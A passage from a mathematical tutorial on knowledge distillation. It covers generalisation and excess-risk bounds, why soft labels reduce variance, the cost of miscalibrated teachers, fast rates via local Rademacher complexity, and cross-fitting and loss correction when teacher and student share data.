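A small gap means the measured mismatch is trustworthy, but it doesn't by itself show that training found a good student. To check that, we compare the trained student $\hat f$ with $f^*$, the student in $F$ with the lowest teacher-matching risk on $Q$. The difference $M_Q(\hat f)-M_Q(f^*)$ is the excess risk.

Suppose training comes within $\eta$ of the smallest measured mismatch in the class. Adding and subtracting the measured mismatches of both students gives

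$$M_Q(\hat f)-M_Q(f^*)=\big[M_Q(\hat f)-\widehat{M}_n(\hat f)\big]+\big[\widehat{M}_n(\hat f)-\widehat{M}_n(f^*)\big]+\big[\widehat{M}_n(f^*)-M_Q(f^*)\big].$$

The trained student's gap needs the full theorem, because $\hat f$ depends on the data. The difference between the two measured mismatches is at most $\eta$. The remaining bracket involves only $f^*$, which depends on $Q$, $t$ and $F$ but not on the transfer set, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single function is enough. Allowing $\delta/2$ for each of the two probabilistic steps, with probability at least $1-\delta$

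$$M_Q(\hat f)\le M_Q(f^*)+\eta+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(F)+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In the linear example with 10,000 inputs, the last two terms add up to about 0.133. The shortfall $\eta$ must be measured in the same loss $d$ as the other terms. A student that minimises cross-entropy may still have an average $d$ some way above the smallest achievable.

If $P=Q$, adding the teacher's error to this bound gives a bound on the student's task risk. Suppose the teacher's task risk is 0.05, the best linear student differs from the teacher by 0.03 on average, and training finds the minimum exactly. With probability at least 99%, the trained student's task risk is then at most $0.05+0.03+0.133$, or about 0.21. A hundred times as many inputs would lower the bound to about 0.093, of which 0.08 comes from the teacher's error and the limits of the student class.

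## Soft labels, variance and the cost of an imperfect teacher

The last term in the bounds so far, the teacher's task risk, combines the teacher's mistakes with randomness in the labels. Suppose an input has label 1 with probability 0.7 and label 0 otherwise, and the teacher assigns probability 0.7 to label 1. Under the truncated loss $d$, the teacher's task risk is $0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42$, even though its output matches the true probability. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) separates the teacher's mistakes from label randomness by comparing the teacher's outputs with the Bayes probabilities instead of individual labels.

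The Bayes probability $p^*_k(x)$ is the true probability that input $x$ has label $k$. If nine in ten scans that look exactly like $x$ come from healthy patients, the Bayes probability of "healthy" is 0.9, and a model given only the scan cannot give a better estimate. Throughout this analysis, the transfer set comes from the deployment distribution, so $Q=P$.

Let $\ell(k,f(x))$ be the student's loss on $x$ if the label turns out to be $k$, for any loss between 0 and 1. As before, the task risk weights each possible label by its Bayes probability:

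$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_k p^*_k(x)\,\ell(k,f(x)).$$

Training on hard labels replaces this weighted sum with the loss on one randomly drawn label $y_i$ per input. A "Bayes teacher", which outputs the Bayes probabilities, would supply the whole sum. The two empirical risks are

$$\widehat R(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(y_i,f(x_i)),\qquad \widehat R^*(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_k p^*_k(x_i)\,\ell(k,f(x_i)).$$

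### Why Bayes probabilities reduce variance

For any student $f$ chosen in advance, both empirical risks have expectation $R(f)$, and the variance of $\widehat R^*(f)$ is never larger than that of $\widehat R(f)$ (Menon and colleagues, Lemma 1).

To prove it, write $Z=\ell(y,f(x))$ for the hard-label loss on one random example, and $g(x)=\mathbb{E}[Z\mid x]$ for the loss averaged over the labels that $x$ could have. The average of $g(x)$ over inputs equals the average of $Z$, which is $R(f)$, so both estimates are right on average. Averaging $n$ independent terms divides the variance by $n$ in both cases, so we only need to compare $Z$ with $g(x)$. They have the same mean, so their variances differ by $\mathbb{E}[Z^2]-\mathbb{E}[g(x)^2]$. At any given $x$, the difference $\mathbb{E}[Z^2\mid x]-g(x)^2$ is the variance of the loss over the possible labels, which cannot be negative. Hence

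$$\mathrm{Var}(Z)=\mathrm{Var}(g(x))+\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}(Z\mid x).$$

As Zheng and Yang (2024) point out in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching*, this is the law of total variance. Hard labels contribute the last term, and Bayes probabilities remove it. The two variances are equal only if, at every input, the student has the same loss on every label that could occur. This condition holds when the input determines the label, so soft labels do not reduce the variance on such a task.

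A simple example has two labels, 0 and 1, and two equally common kinds of input, A and B. Label 1 has probability 0.9 on A and 0.3 on B. The student predicts 1 on A and 0 on B, and its loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. It is wrong 10% of the time on A and 30% on B, so its risk is 0.2.

With hard labels, each loss is 0 or 1 with mean 0.2, so its variance is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. With Bayes probabilities, the loss is 0.1 on every A and 0.3 on every B, so its variance is 0.01. On 100 examples, the standard error of the estimated risk is 0.04 with hard labels and 0.01 with Bayes probabilities. Reaching a standard error of 0.01 with hard labels would take 1,600 examples. The variance that remains with Bayes probabilities arises because the proportion of As and Bs in the sample varies by chance, which no choice of labels can change.

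### A bound that uses the variance

Lemma 1 doesn't help with the bounds of the previous section, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the loss, and the range is the same for both kinds of label. Bennett's inequality (1962) also uses the variance $V$ of the loss on one example. In the form given by Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, a student chosen in advance satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

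$$R(f)-\widehat R(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

A loss between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most $1/4$, and at that value the square-root term in Bennett's inequality equals Hoeffding's bound. At lower variances the term is $2\sqrt V$ times Hoeffding's bound, and at zero variance only the $1/n$ term remains. For the student above, with $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap by 0.015 whichever labels the engineer uses. Bennett's bounds it by 0.012 with hard labels and 0.003 with Bayes probabilities.

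In practice $V$ is unknown, so Maurer and Pontil replace it with the sample variance $V_n(f)$, computed from the losses, and then extend the bound to a class of students. For an infinite class they use the covering number, the number of representative students needed so that, on any $2n$ inputs, every student's losses are within $1/n$ of some representative's. Let $\mathcal M$ be ten times this number.

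Menon and colleagues' Proposition 2 applies this result to the Bayes-distilled risk. With Maurer and Pontil's constants, for independent inputs and $n\ge16$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

$$R(f)\le\widehat R^*(f)+\sqrt{\frac{18\,V^*_n(f)\ln(\mathcal M/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{15\ln(\mathcal M/\delta)}{n-1},$$

where $V^*_n(f)$ is the sample variance of the Bayes-weighted losses.

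A bound based on range makes the same allowance for every student in the class. In Proposition 2, the allowance depends on the student because the variance multiplies the slow $1/\sqrt n$ term. For a class of five million students, again with 10,000 inputs and $\delta=0.01$, the range-only bound on the gap is 0.032. If the sample variances match the true ones in the example, Maurer and Pontil's bound for finite classes gives 0.031 with hard labels and 0.011 with Bayes probabilities.

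For infinite classes the constants are much larger. If $\ln(\mathcal M/\delta)=20$, the last term of Proposition 2 alone is 0.03 at $n=10{,}000$, so the advantage of low variance appears only with larger samples. The hard-label bound also has its own covering number, and Lemma 1 compares only the variances. Cross-entropy needs extra care because it has no upper limit. Menon and colleagues suggest keeping it bounded in practice with regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

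### What an imperfect teacher costs

A real teacher outputs probabilities $t_k(x)$ that differ from the Bayes probabilities. The student then minimises the distilled risk

$$\widetilde R(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_k t_k(x_i)\,\ell(k,f(x_i)).$$

Proposition 3 bounds how far this is from the true risk for a student chosen in advance, assuming that the teacher and student train on separate samples. (Dao and colleagues later treated the case of shared data.) The mean squared error of any estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. The variance of $\widetilde R(f)$ is $1/n$ times the variance of one teacher-weighted loss. Its bias is

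$$\mathbb{E}\,\widetilde R(f)-R(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_k\big(t_k(x)-p^*_k(x)\big)\,\ell(k,f(x)).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum at each $x$ is at most the length of the vector $t(x)-p^*(x)$ times the length of the vector of losses. With $K$ classes and losses between 0 and 1, the second length is at most $c=\sqrt K$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\widetilde R(f)-R(f))^2\big]\le\frac1n\mathrm{Var}\Big[\sum_k t_k(x)\,\ell(k,f(x))\Big]+c^2\big(\mathbb{E}_x\lVert t(x)-p^*(x)\rVert_2\big)^2.$$

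More inputs reduce the variance term in proportion to $1/n$ but leave the teacher's term unchanged. The factor $c$ is 10 for 100 classes, but we can avoid it by measuring distance as a sum of absolute differences. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so if the teacher's are too high for some classes, they are too low by the same total for others. With losses between 0 and 1, the bias is therefore at most the average of $\tfrac12\sum_k\lvert t_k(x)-p^*_k(x)\rvert$, whatever the number of classes.

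If the teacher in the example is slightly overconfident and puts the probability of label 1 at 0.92 on A and 0.28 on B, the student's teacher-weighted loss is 0.08 on A and 0.28 on B. These average to a distilled risk of 0.18 instead of 0.20.

| Labels | Bias | Variance per example | Mean squared error, $n=100$ | Mean squared error, $n=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hard labels | 0 | 0.16 | 0.0016 | 0.00016 |
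| Bayes probabilities | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Overconfident teacher | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.00041 |

The teacher's labels give a better estimate than true labels up to 375 examples, and a worse one after that. Even with unlimited labels from this teacher, the squared error would be 0.0004, the same as with 400 true labels. *Why distillation helps* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, gives the general rule that, for a student with plenty of unlabelled inputs, the teacher's bias has to be smaller than the statistical error of learning from the available labelled examples.

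An engineer who has some true labels can also train on both those and the teacher's outputs. Fang and colleagues describe a Bayesian interpretation of the usual mixed objective, in which the teacher's output acts as prior information about the student's probabilities. If the teacher's part of the loss has weight $\lambda$, each input in effect has one real label plus $\lambda$ imaginary ones, split between the classes in proportion to the teacher's probabilities. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the effect of label noise but increases the effect of the teacher's bias.

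Menon and colleagues' Proposition 4 extends the guarantee to every student in the class by combining the bias calculation with Maurer and Pontil's inequality:

$$R(f)\le\widetilde R(f)+\text{(variance-dependent terms)}+c\;\mathbb{E}_x\lVert t(x)-p^*(x)\rVert_2.$$

The last term replaces the teacher's task risk. In the earlier example, the input's label is 1 with probability 0.7 and the teacher outputs exactly 0.7. A student that always outputs 1 has a true risk of 0.3. Its mismatch with the teacher is also 0.3 and the teacher's task risk is 0.42, so the earlier bound gives $0.3+0.42=0.72$ even with unlimited data. In Proposition 4, the last term is zero and the distilled risk is 0.3, so the bound equals the true risk with unlimited data.

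The teacher also learned from a finite sample, and a different sample would have produced a different teacher. The expected squared distance $\lVert t(x)-p^*(x)\rVert_2^2$ therefore splits into the squared bias of the average teacher and the variance of individual teachers around that average. A larger teacher can usually get closer to the Bayes probabilities on average, but its outputs may vary more from sample to sample. Menon and colleagues note that recent work on neural networks disputes whether larger models always vary more. Their proposition doesn't depend on this, because it only requires the total distance to be small.

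### Why a more accurate teacher can teach worse

A classifier's accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. The overconfident teacher in the example predicts the same classes as the Bayes teacher, so it is equally accurate, but its soft labels are worse. A third teacher could predict the right class slightly more often and still give every prediction a probability of 0.99.

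Neural networks tend towards this kind of overconfidence. Cross-entropy on a hard label keeps falling as the predicted probability of that label approaches 1, so training pushes confidence up even on inputs where several labels are plausible. Raising the temperature partly undoes this, which gives a statistical reason for a technique that engineers had adopted because it worked in practice.

Menon and colleagues tested the theory on a problem where they knew the Bayes probabilities. The inputs came from two 10-dimensional Gaussian clouds, one for each class, centred at 0.25 and −0.25 in every coordinate. The clouds overlap so much that the best classifier is right only 78.5% of the time. The students were logistic regressions trained on 5 to 500 inputs, with either hard labels or Bayes probabilities. They ran 100 trials at each size and measured accuracy on 10,000 test inputs. Students trained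 on Bayes probabilities were clearly more accurate on small samples, and the gap narrowed as $n$ grew. In a related test with 100 training inputs, the advantage was larger when the clouds were closer together and the labels therefore noisier.

This problem suits soft labels unusually well. The log-odds of the Bayes probability are exactly a weighted sum of the ten coordinates, so about ten inputs with exact probabilities are enough to solve for the weights. With hard labels, the student has to average out the noise in the labels.

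On the same data they built a family of teachers by pushing every Bayes probability towards one half or towards 0 and 1, but never across one half, so the teachers differed in their probabilities but not in their accuracy. The student did best with the undistorted probabilities and got worse in both directions. The teachers' accuracy therefore cannot explain the difference.

The Bayes probabilities are unknown for photographs, but we can still rank teachers by their log-loss on a test set, which is the average of $-\ln t_y(x)$ over the test examples, where $y$ is the true label. The expected log-loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) from the Bayes probabilities to the teacher's, plus a constant that is the same for all teachers. A lower log-loss therefore means that the teacher's probabilities are closer to the Bayes probabilities,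 up to sampling error.

Menon and colleagues used this measure on CIFAR-100 with residual networks, a standard type of image classifier. They trained teachers with 8, 14, 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers and distilled each into an 8-layer student. The teachers' accuracy rose with depth, but their log-loss was lowest at 14 layers and then rose, as did their calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The 14-layer teacher produced the best student.

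A rival explanation is that a small student may struggle to copy a much larger teacher. To check this, Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment with students of 14 and 20 layers and found the same general trends. Their decision-tree tests give clearer evidence because the Bayes probabilities are known. They trained teacher trees of depth 4 to 8 on 5,000 examples and distilled each into a tree of depth 4. Over 100 trials, the depth-6 teacher had the lowest squared error against the Bayes probabilities and produced the best student. Deeper teachers had less bias but more variance.

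Menon and colleagues caution that Proposition 3 "may be loose, and further is not a lower bound". A teacher with poor probabilities can still produce a good student. In the example with inputs A and B, a teacher that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 badly underestimates the risk, but the student that minimises its distilled risk still makes the best possible prediction on every input. Real networks also depart slightly from the theory. When they distilled a 32-layer network into a 14-layer one on CIFAR-100, the teacher's squared error was lowest at temperature 2, but the student was most accurate at temperature 3.

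Zheng and Yang point out that the analysis also does not explain why a lower distilled risk should mean fewer classification errors. They fill this gap with a later result that a classifier's error rate is at most its expected cross-entropy against the Bayes probabilities. This holds with logarithms to base 2, because a student that picks the wrong class has given the true class a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that example is at least 1.

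### Calibrated and Bayesian teachers

If the quality of a teacher's probabilities matters more than its accuracy, engineers should choose and train teachers differently. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled 17 CIFAR-100 teachers into each of two student architectures. The teacher's calibration error accounted for 92% and 90% of the variation in student accuracy, compared with 68% and 56% for the teacher's accuracy. The 17 teachers differed in other ways too, so the correlation doesn't show that calibration was the cause. They tested this more directly by changing a teacher's temperature, which recalibrates it without affecting its accuracy. In six teacher-student pairs with similar architectures, this raised the student's accuracy by between 0.13 and 0.99 percentage points. These gains fit the theory but are modest, and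 the smallest is within the variation between runs.

Good calibration is also a weaker property than matching the Bayes probabilities. If 100 classes are equally common, a teacher that assigns each class a probability of 1% on every input is perfectly calibrated but teaches the student nothing about any particular input.

Two papers from 2026 look at training itself, where Menon and colleagues considered only the risk that training minimises. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) analyses the successive students that gradient descent produces on the way to the minimum. Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, study stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the student's weights $w$ after each randomly drawn example. With step size $\alpha$, their bound after $s$ steps is

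$$\mathbb{E}\lVert w_s-w^*\rVert^2\le(1-\alpha\mu)^s\,\lVert w_0-w^*\rVert^2+\frac{2\alpha}{\mu}\,\sigma^2.$$

Here $w^*$ is the best setting of the weights, $\mu$ describes how sharply the risk curves around it, and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared gradient of the loss on a single example at $w^*$. The first term shrinks with every step, while the second keeps the student moving around the optimum. With hard labels $\sigma^2$ is positive, because even at $w^*$ the gradient on an example depends on which label was drawn. With exact Bayes probabilities, the best student has the smallest possible loss on every input, so every gradient is zero at $w^*$ and the second term disappears. The range of step sizes for which the theorem holds also doubles.

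The theorem assumes that the risk is smooth and nearly convex, and that the student can represent the Bayes probabilities exactly. The last condition often fails when a small student is trained on a large teacher's outputs.

For an imperfect teacher, Morad and colleagues add random noise with mean zero and variance $\nu$ to each Bayes probability. Let $J_k(x)$ be the gradient of the student's $k$-th probability with respect to its weights. Then $\sigma^2$ is the average over inputs of

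$$\sum_k\frac{\lVert J_k(x)\rVert^2}{p^*_k(x)}\ \text{ for hard labels},\qquad \nu\sum_k\frac{\lVert J_k(x)\rVert^2}{p^*_k(x)^2}\ \text{ for the noisy teacher.}$$

A term-by-term comparison of the sums shows that the teacher's labels are less noisy whenever $\nu$ is below the smallest Bayes probability. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is demanding with 100 classes. The model also leaves out systematic overconfidence, because its noise averages to zero. It therefore describes the teacher's variance but not the bias that remains in Proposition 3 however many inputs the student sees.

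Morad and colleagues recommend Bayesian neural networks as teachers. Such a network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, and it predicts by averaging the class probabilities from several random draws of the weights. This usually makes it less overconfident. Fang and colleagues recount that researchers distilled Bayesian teachers as early as 2015, but mainly to avoid averaging many predictions each time they used the model.

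The 2026 experiments covered 12 teacher–student pairs on CIFAR-100, with five runs for each of six training settings. In all 12 pairs, students were more accurate when their teacher had been trained from scratch as a Bayesian network than when they had an ordinary teacher, by 0.81 to 4.27 percentage points. In the pair with the largest gain, student accuracy rose from 69.36% to 73.63%, although the Bayesian teacher was only 0.26 points more accurate than the ordinary one. In the pair used to illustrate stability, the student's test accuracy varied 30% less over the last 50 epochs with the Bayesian teacher.

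Better teacher accuracy might explain part of the gain in two of the pairs, where the Bayesian teacher was 3.3 points more accurate. The Laplace approximation, which takes less computation, turns an already trained network into a Bayesian one. Teachers made this way were all about half a point less accurate than the originals, yet their students were better in 11 of the 12 pairs, by up to 3.16 points, so better teacher accuracy cannot explain these results.

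Training the teacher with squared error instead of cross-entropy, another method meant to improve its probabilities, did worse. One teacher trained this way, an 18-layer residual network, was more accurate than its cross-entropy counterpart (74.56% against 73.23%), but its student was less accurate than the counterpart's student (75.01% against 75.92%).

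## Faster rates, and what happens when teacher and student share data

With a fixed teacher, halving the bound on the generalisation gap required four times as many inputs. The proof bounds the largest gap of any student in $F$, including students that disagree with the teacher on half of all inputs. The measured mismatch of such students varies a lot from sample to sample, but training would never return one of them when $F$ contains much better ones. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) point out in *Local Rademacher Complexities* that a bound based on the complexity of the whole class therefore falls no faster than about $1/\sqrt n$. They get faster rates by measuring complexity only on a small part of the class.

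### Complexity near the best student

Suppose for now that the teacher is still fixed, the loss is the squared difference, and all outputs lie between −1 and 1. Let $f^*$ be the student in $F$ with the lowest expected loss. On an input $x$, the loss of another student $f$ differs from that of $f^*$ by

$$(f-t)^2-(f^*-t)^2=(f-f^*)(f+f^*-2t),$$

which is at most $4\lvert f(x)-f^*(x)\rvert$ in size. If $f$ is close to $f^*$, the two losses nearly cancel on each input, so chance has little effect on the comparison.

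*A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) shows how this changes the rate by first comparing $f^*$ with a single alternative. Suppose the alternative's expected loss is higher by $e$, and the difference between the two losses on a single input has standard deviation $s$. Averaged over $n$ inputs, the difference has a sampling error of about $s/\sqrt n$, so the alternative is likely to have a lower average loss than $f^*$ on the transfer set only if $e$ is at most about $s/\sqrt n$. If $s$ is a constant, this gives the familiar $1/\sqrt n$ rate. But if $s^2\le ce$ for some constant $c$, the condition becomes $e\le\sqrt{ce/n}$, which simplifies to $e\le c/n$.

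A real class contains many rivals, so the bound must also allow for the luckiest of them. Write $\lVert g\rVert=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,g(x)^2}$ for the typical size of a function on new inputs. The localised Rademacher complexity of a class $G$ at radius $r$ is the ordinary complexity without the functions larger than $r$:

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(G,r)=\mathbb{E}\sup_{g\in G,\,\lVert g\rVert\le r}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i).$$

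Here $G$ contains the differences $f-f^*$, along with scaled-down copies of them, which ensure that the complexity grows no faster than in proportion to $r$. The critical radius $r_n$ is the smallest $r>0$ for which

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(G,r)\le r^2.$$

Up to constants, the left side is how much a student at distance $r$ from $f^*$ can gain by chance, and the right side is how much worse it really is than $f^*$. Well beyond the critical radius, the real difference is larger than the gain from chance, so training is unlikely to produce a student that far away. The trained student's squared distance from $f^*$ is therefore about $r_n^2$, plus a term of order $\ln(1/\delta)/n$.

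For a linear student with $d$ features (here $d$ is a number, not the truncated loss), we can work out the critical radius by hand. Choose the features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d$ so that each has mean square 1 and the product of any two averages to zero. This is always possible without changing the class, as long as no feature is a combination of the others. A function $g(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$ then has $\lVert g\rVert$ equal to the length of $w$, and the calculation from the earlier linear example gives

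$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(G,r)\le\frac rn\,\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\phi(x_i)\Big\rVert\le\frac rn\sqrt{nd}=r\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

This is at most $r^2$ once $r\ge\sqrt{d/n}$, so the squared error is of order $d/n$, and doubling the number of inputs halves it. With 10 features and 10,000 inputs, $d/n$ is 0.001, whereas the same formula at radius 1 gives 0.032.

The rate depends on the student's function class. If a linear student has $p$ weights but only $k$ of them are nonzero, van der Laan gives a squared critical radius of order $k\ln(ep/k)/n$. A student with 100 nonzero weights out of a million therefore learns about as fast as one with 1,000 features. For functions of $D$ coordinates with $s$ derivatives, where $2s>D$, the rate is $n^{-2s/(2s+D)}$, which lies between $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n$.

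The fast rate applies to the excess risk, not to the generalisation gap itself. If the best student has a mismatch of 0.08, its measured mismatch still fluctuates by about $1/\sqrt n$. The exception is a student that matches the teacher almost perfectly on the transfer set. For students and teachers that answer yes or no, a result of Bartlett and colleagues gives

$$M_Q(f)\le2\widehat M_n(f)+c\,\frac{V\ln(n/V)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

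where $c$ is a constant and $V$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. If the measured mismatch is zero, the whole bound falls almost as fast as $1/n$. The constants can be large, though. In their general theorem, one version multiplies the complexity term by 704, and a refinement lowers this to 6.

### What the fast rate requires

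The argument requires $s^2\le ce$, which means that a student whose expected loss is close to the best must also have outputs close to those of $f^*$. Three conditions together guarantee this inequality.

As before, the outputs and losses must be bounded. The loss must also be strongly convex in the student's output, which means it curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. Squared error has this property, but the truncated absolute loss doesn't. The loss doesn't have to be convex in the student's weights, a requirement that would rule out neural networks.

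The student class must also be convex, meaning that the average of any two students is also in the class. Suppose instead that $F$ contains only two students, one that always outputs 1 and one that always outputs −1, and that the teacher's outputs average very close to zero. Both students have nearly the same expected loss, but on any one input their losses differ by $4\lvert t(x)\rvert$. Which student fits the transfer set better is therefore largely due to chance, and the excess risk can be as large as $1/\sqrt n$. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't form a convex class, because representing the average of two networks usually requires a larger network.

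### When the teacher trained on the same inputs

The fixed-teacher bound doesn't apply when the student reuses the teacher's training inputs. Dao and colleagues proved in 2021 that a fast rate is still possible, but the bound again depends on the teacher's complexity.

Their theorem compares the trained student $\hat f$ with $f_0$, the student in $F$ that would have the lowest expected distillation loss if the Bayes probabilities $p^*$ replaced the teacher's probabilities $t$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

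$$\lVert\hat f-f_0\rVert^2\le\frac{c}{\sigma^2}\Big(C^2H^2\mu^2\,r^2+\lVert\Gamma(t-p^*)\rVert^2\Big),\qquad r=r_n+c_0\sqrt{\frac{\ln(c_1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$, $c_0$ and $c_1$ are universal constants. The left side is the squared difference between the two students' outputs, summed over classes and averaged over new inputs.

The number $\sigma$ measures the curvature of the loss, $H$ bounds the size of the loss differences, and $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss can change with the student's output. The constant $C$ keeps the difference between a student and $f_0$ from being concentrated on a few rare inputs. The theorem also holds without $C$ if $\mu$ is the steepest slope on any input instead of an average.

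The critical radius $r_n$ is now that of a larger class, which contains the loss differences $\ell(f(x),p(x))-\ell(f_0(x),p(x))$ for every student $f$ in $F$ and every teacher $p$ that training could have produced. When the loss is half the squared difference between the student's output and $\ln p(x)$, each loss difference includes the product of $f(x)-f_0(x)$ and $\ln p(x)$. A flexible teacher class can therefore fit random signs through this product, even if the student class contains only constants.

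Including the teacher class can make $r_n^2$ much larger. Suppose the student class has VC dimension 100 (in a version for real-valued functions), the teacher class has 10,000, and there are a million examples. Up to constants, $r_n^2$ is $V\ln(n)/n$, where $V$ is the VC dimension. This gives 0.0014 for the student class alone and 0.14 with the teacher class included.

The last term is the teacher's error, weighted by a matrix $\Gamma$ that measures how strongly the teacher's probabilities affect the student's targets. For the squared loss on log-probabilities, this term is exactly the mean squared difference between $\ln t$ and $\ln p^*$, so the same absolute error adds more when the probability is small. A teacher that outputs 0.51 instead of 0.50 adds 0.0004, while one that outputs 0.03 instead of 0.02 adds 0.16.

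The teacher's error enters squared because of the curvature of the loss, whereas the bound of Menon and colleagues contains the unsquared distance. Let $a$ be the distance between $\hat f$ and $f_0$, $b$ the weighted teacher error, and $\epsilon$ the student's excess loss against the teacher's targets. Wrong targets can make a student at distance $a$ look better by at most $ab$, but curvature makes it worse by at least $\tfrac\sigma2a^2$. So $\tfrac\sigma2a^2\le\epsilon+ab$, and since $ab\le\tfrac\sigma4a^2+b^2/\sigma$, we get $\tfrac\sigma4a^2\le\epsilon+b^2/\sigma$.

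Dao and colleagues list both the squared loss and the softened cross-entropy as strongly convex, but cross-entropy is strongly convex only if the logits are bounded and satisfy a constraint such as summing to zero. The constraint is needed because adding the same number to every logit leaves cross-entropy unchanged. Without strong convexity, the bound contains $r$ in place of $r^2$.

### Two examples where the costs are real

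An upper bound can be loose, so for each term Dao and colleagues also constructed a problem in which the student actually incurs the loss.

In the underfitting example, every input has the same label probabilities. The teacher uses ridge regression, which shrinks its estimates towards zero by dividing each label's share of the data by $1+\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is about $n^{-1/4}$. The student outputs one constant per class and copies the teacher's log-probabilities. With 10,000 examples and two equally common labels, $\lambda$ is 0.1, so the teacher outputs about 0.455 for each class. The student's squared error per class is $(\ln1.1)^2$, or about 0.009. Using the label shares directly would have given an error of about 0.0001. In general, the student's squared error falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, although both models are simple enough to learn at a rate of $1/n$.

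In the overfitting example, the teacher predicts by averaging the labels of nearby training inputs, with weights that grow without limit as the distance shrinks. On a training input it therefore returns that input's own label, except that probabilities of 0 are raised to a small minimum value. The teacher predicts well on new inputs, where its squared error falls as $n^{-4/(4+D)}$ for inputs with $D$ coordinates, but the student sees only the training inputs.

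Suppose label 1 has probability 0.8 everywhere and the floor is 0.001. A student that outputs constants should learn $\ln0.8=-0.22$ for label 1 and $\ln0.2=-1.61$ for the other label. Instead it averages the logs of 1 and 0.001, which gives about $0.2\ln0.001=-1.38$ for label 1 and $0.8\ln0.001=-5.53$ for the other. These scores convert to a probability of 98% for label 1. More data does not correct this, even though it brings the teacher's predictions on new inputs closer to the correct 80%.

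These are worst cases, and a complex teacher doesn't always do this much damage. Dao and colleagues prove another version of the theorem in which the critical radius involves only the student class, but the teacher's error is measured on the training inputs. The teacher's size therefore does no harm, provided its probabilities are accurate on the inputs the student sees. The memorising teacher doesn't meet this condition, because it outputs almost 0 or 1 where the correct probability is 0.8.

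### Cross-fitting

If the trouble is that the teacher has already seen the labels, one remedy is to label each example with a teacher that hasn't. Splitting the data in half would do this, but the student could then learn from only half the examples. Cross-fitting uses all of them:

1. Divide the labelled data into $m$ equal parts, or folds.
2. For each fold, train a teacher on all the other folds and use it to label the inputs in this one.
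3. Train one student on all $n$ inputs with these labels.

Each teacher is fixed once we condition on the other folds, so the critical radius again depends only on the student class. In the overfitting example, cross-fitting reduces the student's squared error from a constant to the teacher's rate, $n^{-4/(4+D)}$.

Using $m$ folds requires training $m$ teachers instead of one, which may be infeasible for a very large model. Each teacher also trains on only part of the data (90% with ten folds). The proof handles each fold separately, so its bound uses the critical radius for $n/m$ examples. For a linear student with $d$ features and ten folds, this gives $10d/n$ instead of $d/n$.

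Splitting the data may be unnecessary if the teacher is simple. van der Laan proves that fitting both stages on the same data can reach the same rate as splitting it, if the student class is smooth enough and the first-stage class isn't too complex. The guide still recommends splitting for neural networks and boosted trees, which are unlikely to meet the complexity condition.

### Loss correction

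Cross-fitting doesn't help when the teacher underfits, because an underfitted teacher is wrong on new inputs too. To correct for underfitting, Dao and colleagues adjust the student's targets using the true labels. The idea comes from *Orthogonal Statistical Learning* (Foster and Syrgkanis, 2019), which studies two-stage learning and shows that if small first-stage errors have no first-order effect on where the loss is lowest, they affect the final result only at second order.

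For the squared loss on log-probabilities, the ideal target for class $k$ is $\ln p^*_k(x)$. Near the teacher's value this is roughly

$$\ln t_k(x)+\frac{p^*_k(x)-t_k(x)}{t_k(x)}.$$

The Bayes probability is unknown, but the label is an unbiased estimate of it. Let $y_k$ be 1 if the example has label $k$ and 0 otherwise. The corrected target is

$$\ln t_k(x)+v_k(x)\,\big(y_k-t_k(x)\big).$$

Setting $v_k=0$ gives ordinary distillation, and $v_k=1/t_k$ gives the full correction. In the underfitting example, the full correction adds 0.1 to the average target, which was too low by 0.095. This reduces the error to 0.005 and the squared error to about 0.00002, which is less than the sampling noise. More generally, with the full correction, the student's squared error depends on the fourth power of the teacher's error instead of the square.

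The difficulty is variance. If the teacher gives a class a probability of 0.01 and that label turns up, the full correction adds 99 to a target of −4.6. Dao and colleagues therefore choose a smaller $v_k$ for each example by minimising

$$v_k^2\,(y_k-t_k)^2+\alpha\Big(\frac1{t_k}-v_k\Big)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between variance and bias. The solution is

$$v_k=\frac{\alpha}{t_k\,\big(\alpha+(y_k-t_k)^2\big)}.$$

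With $\alpha=0.01$, the jump of 99 becomes a jump of 1. Their theorem doesn't quite cover this choice, because it assumes that $v_k$ depends only on the other folds and the input. Here $v_k$ also depends on the example's own label, so the correction no longer averages to zero when the teacher is perfect. Loss correction also needs a true label for every example, so it can't use the large unlabelled transfer sets that make distillation attractive.

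### The experiments of 2021

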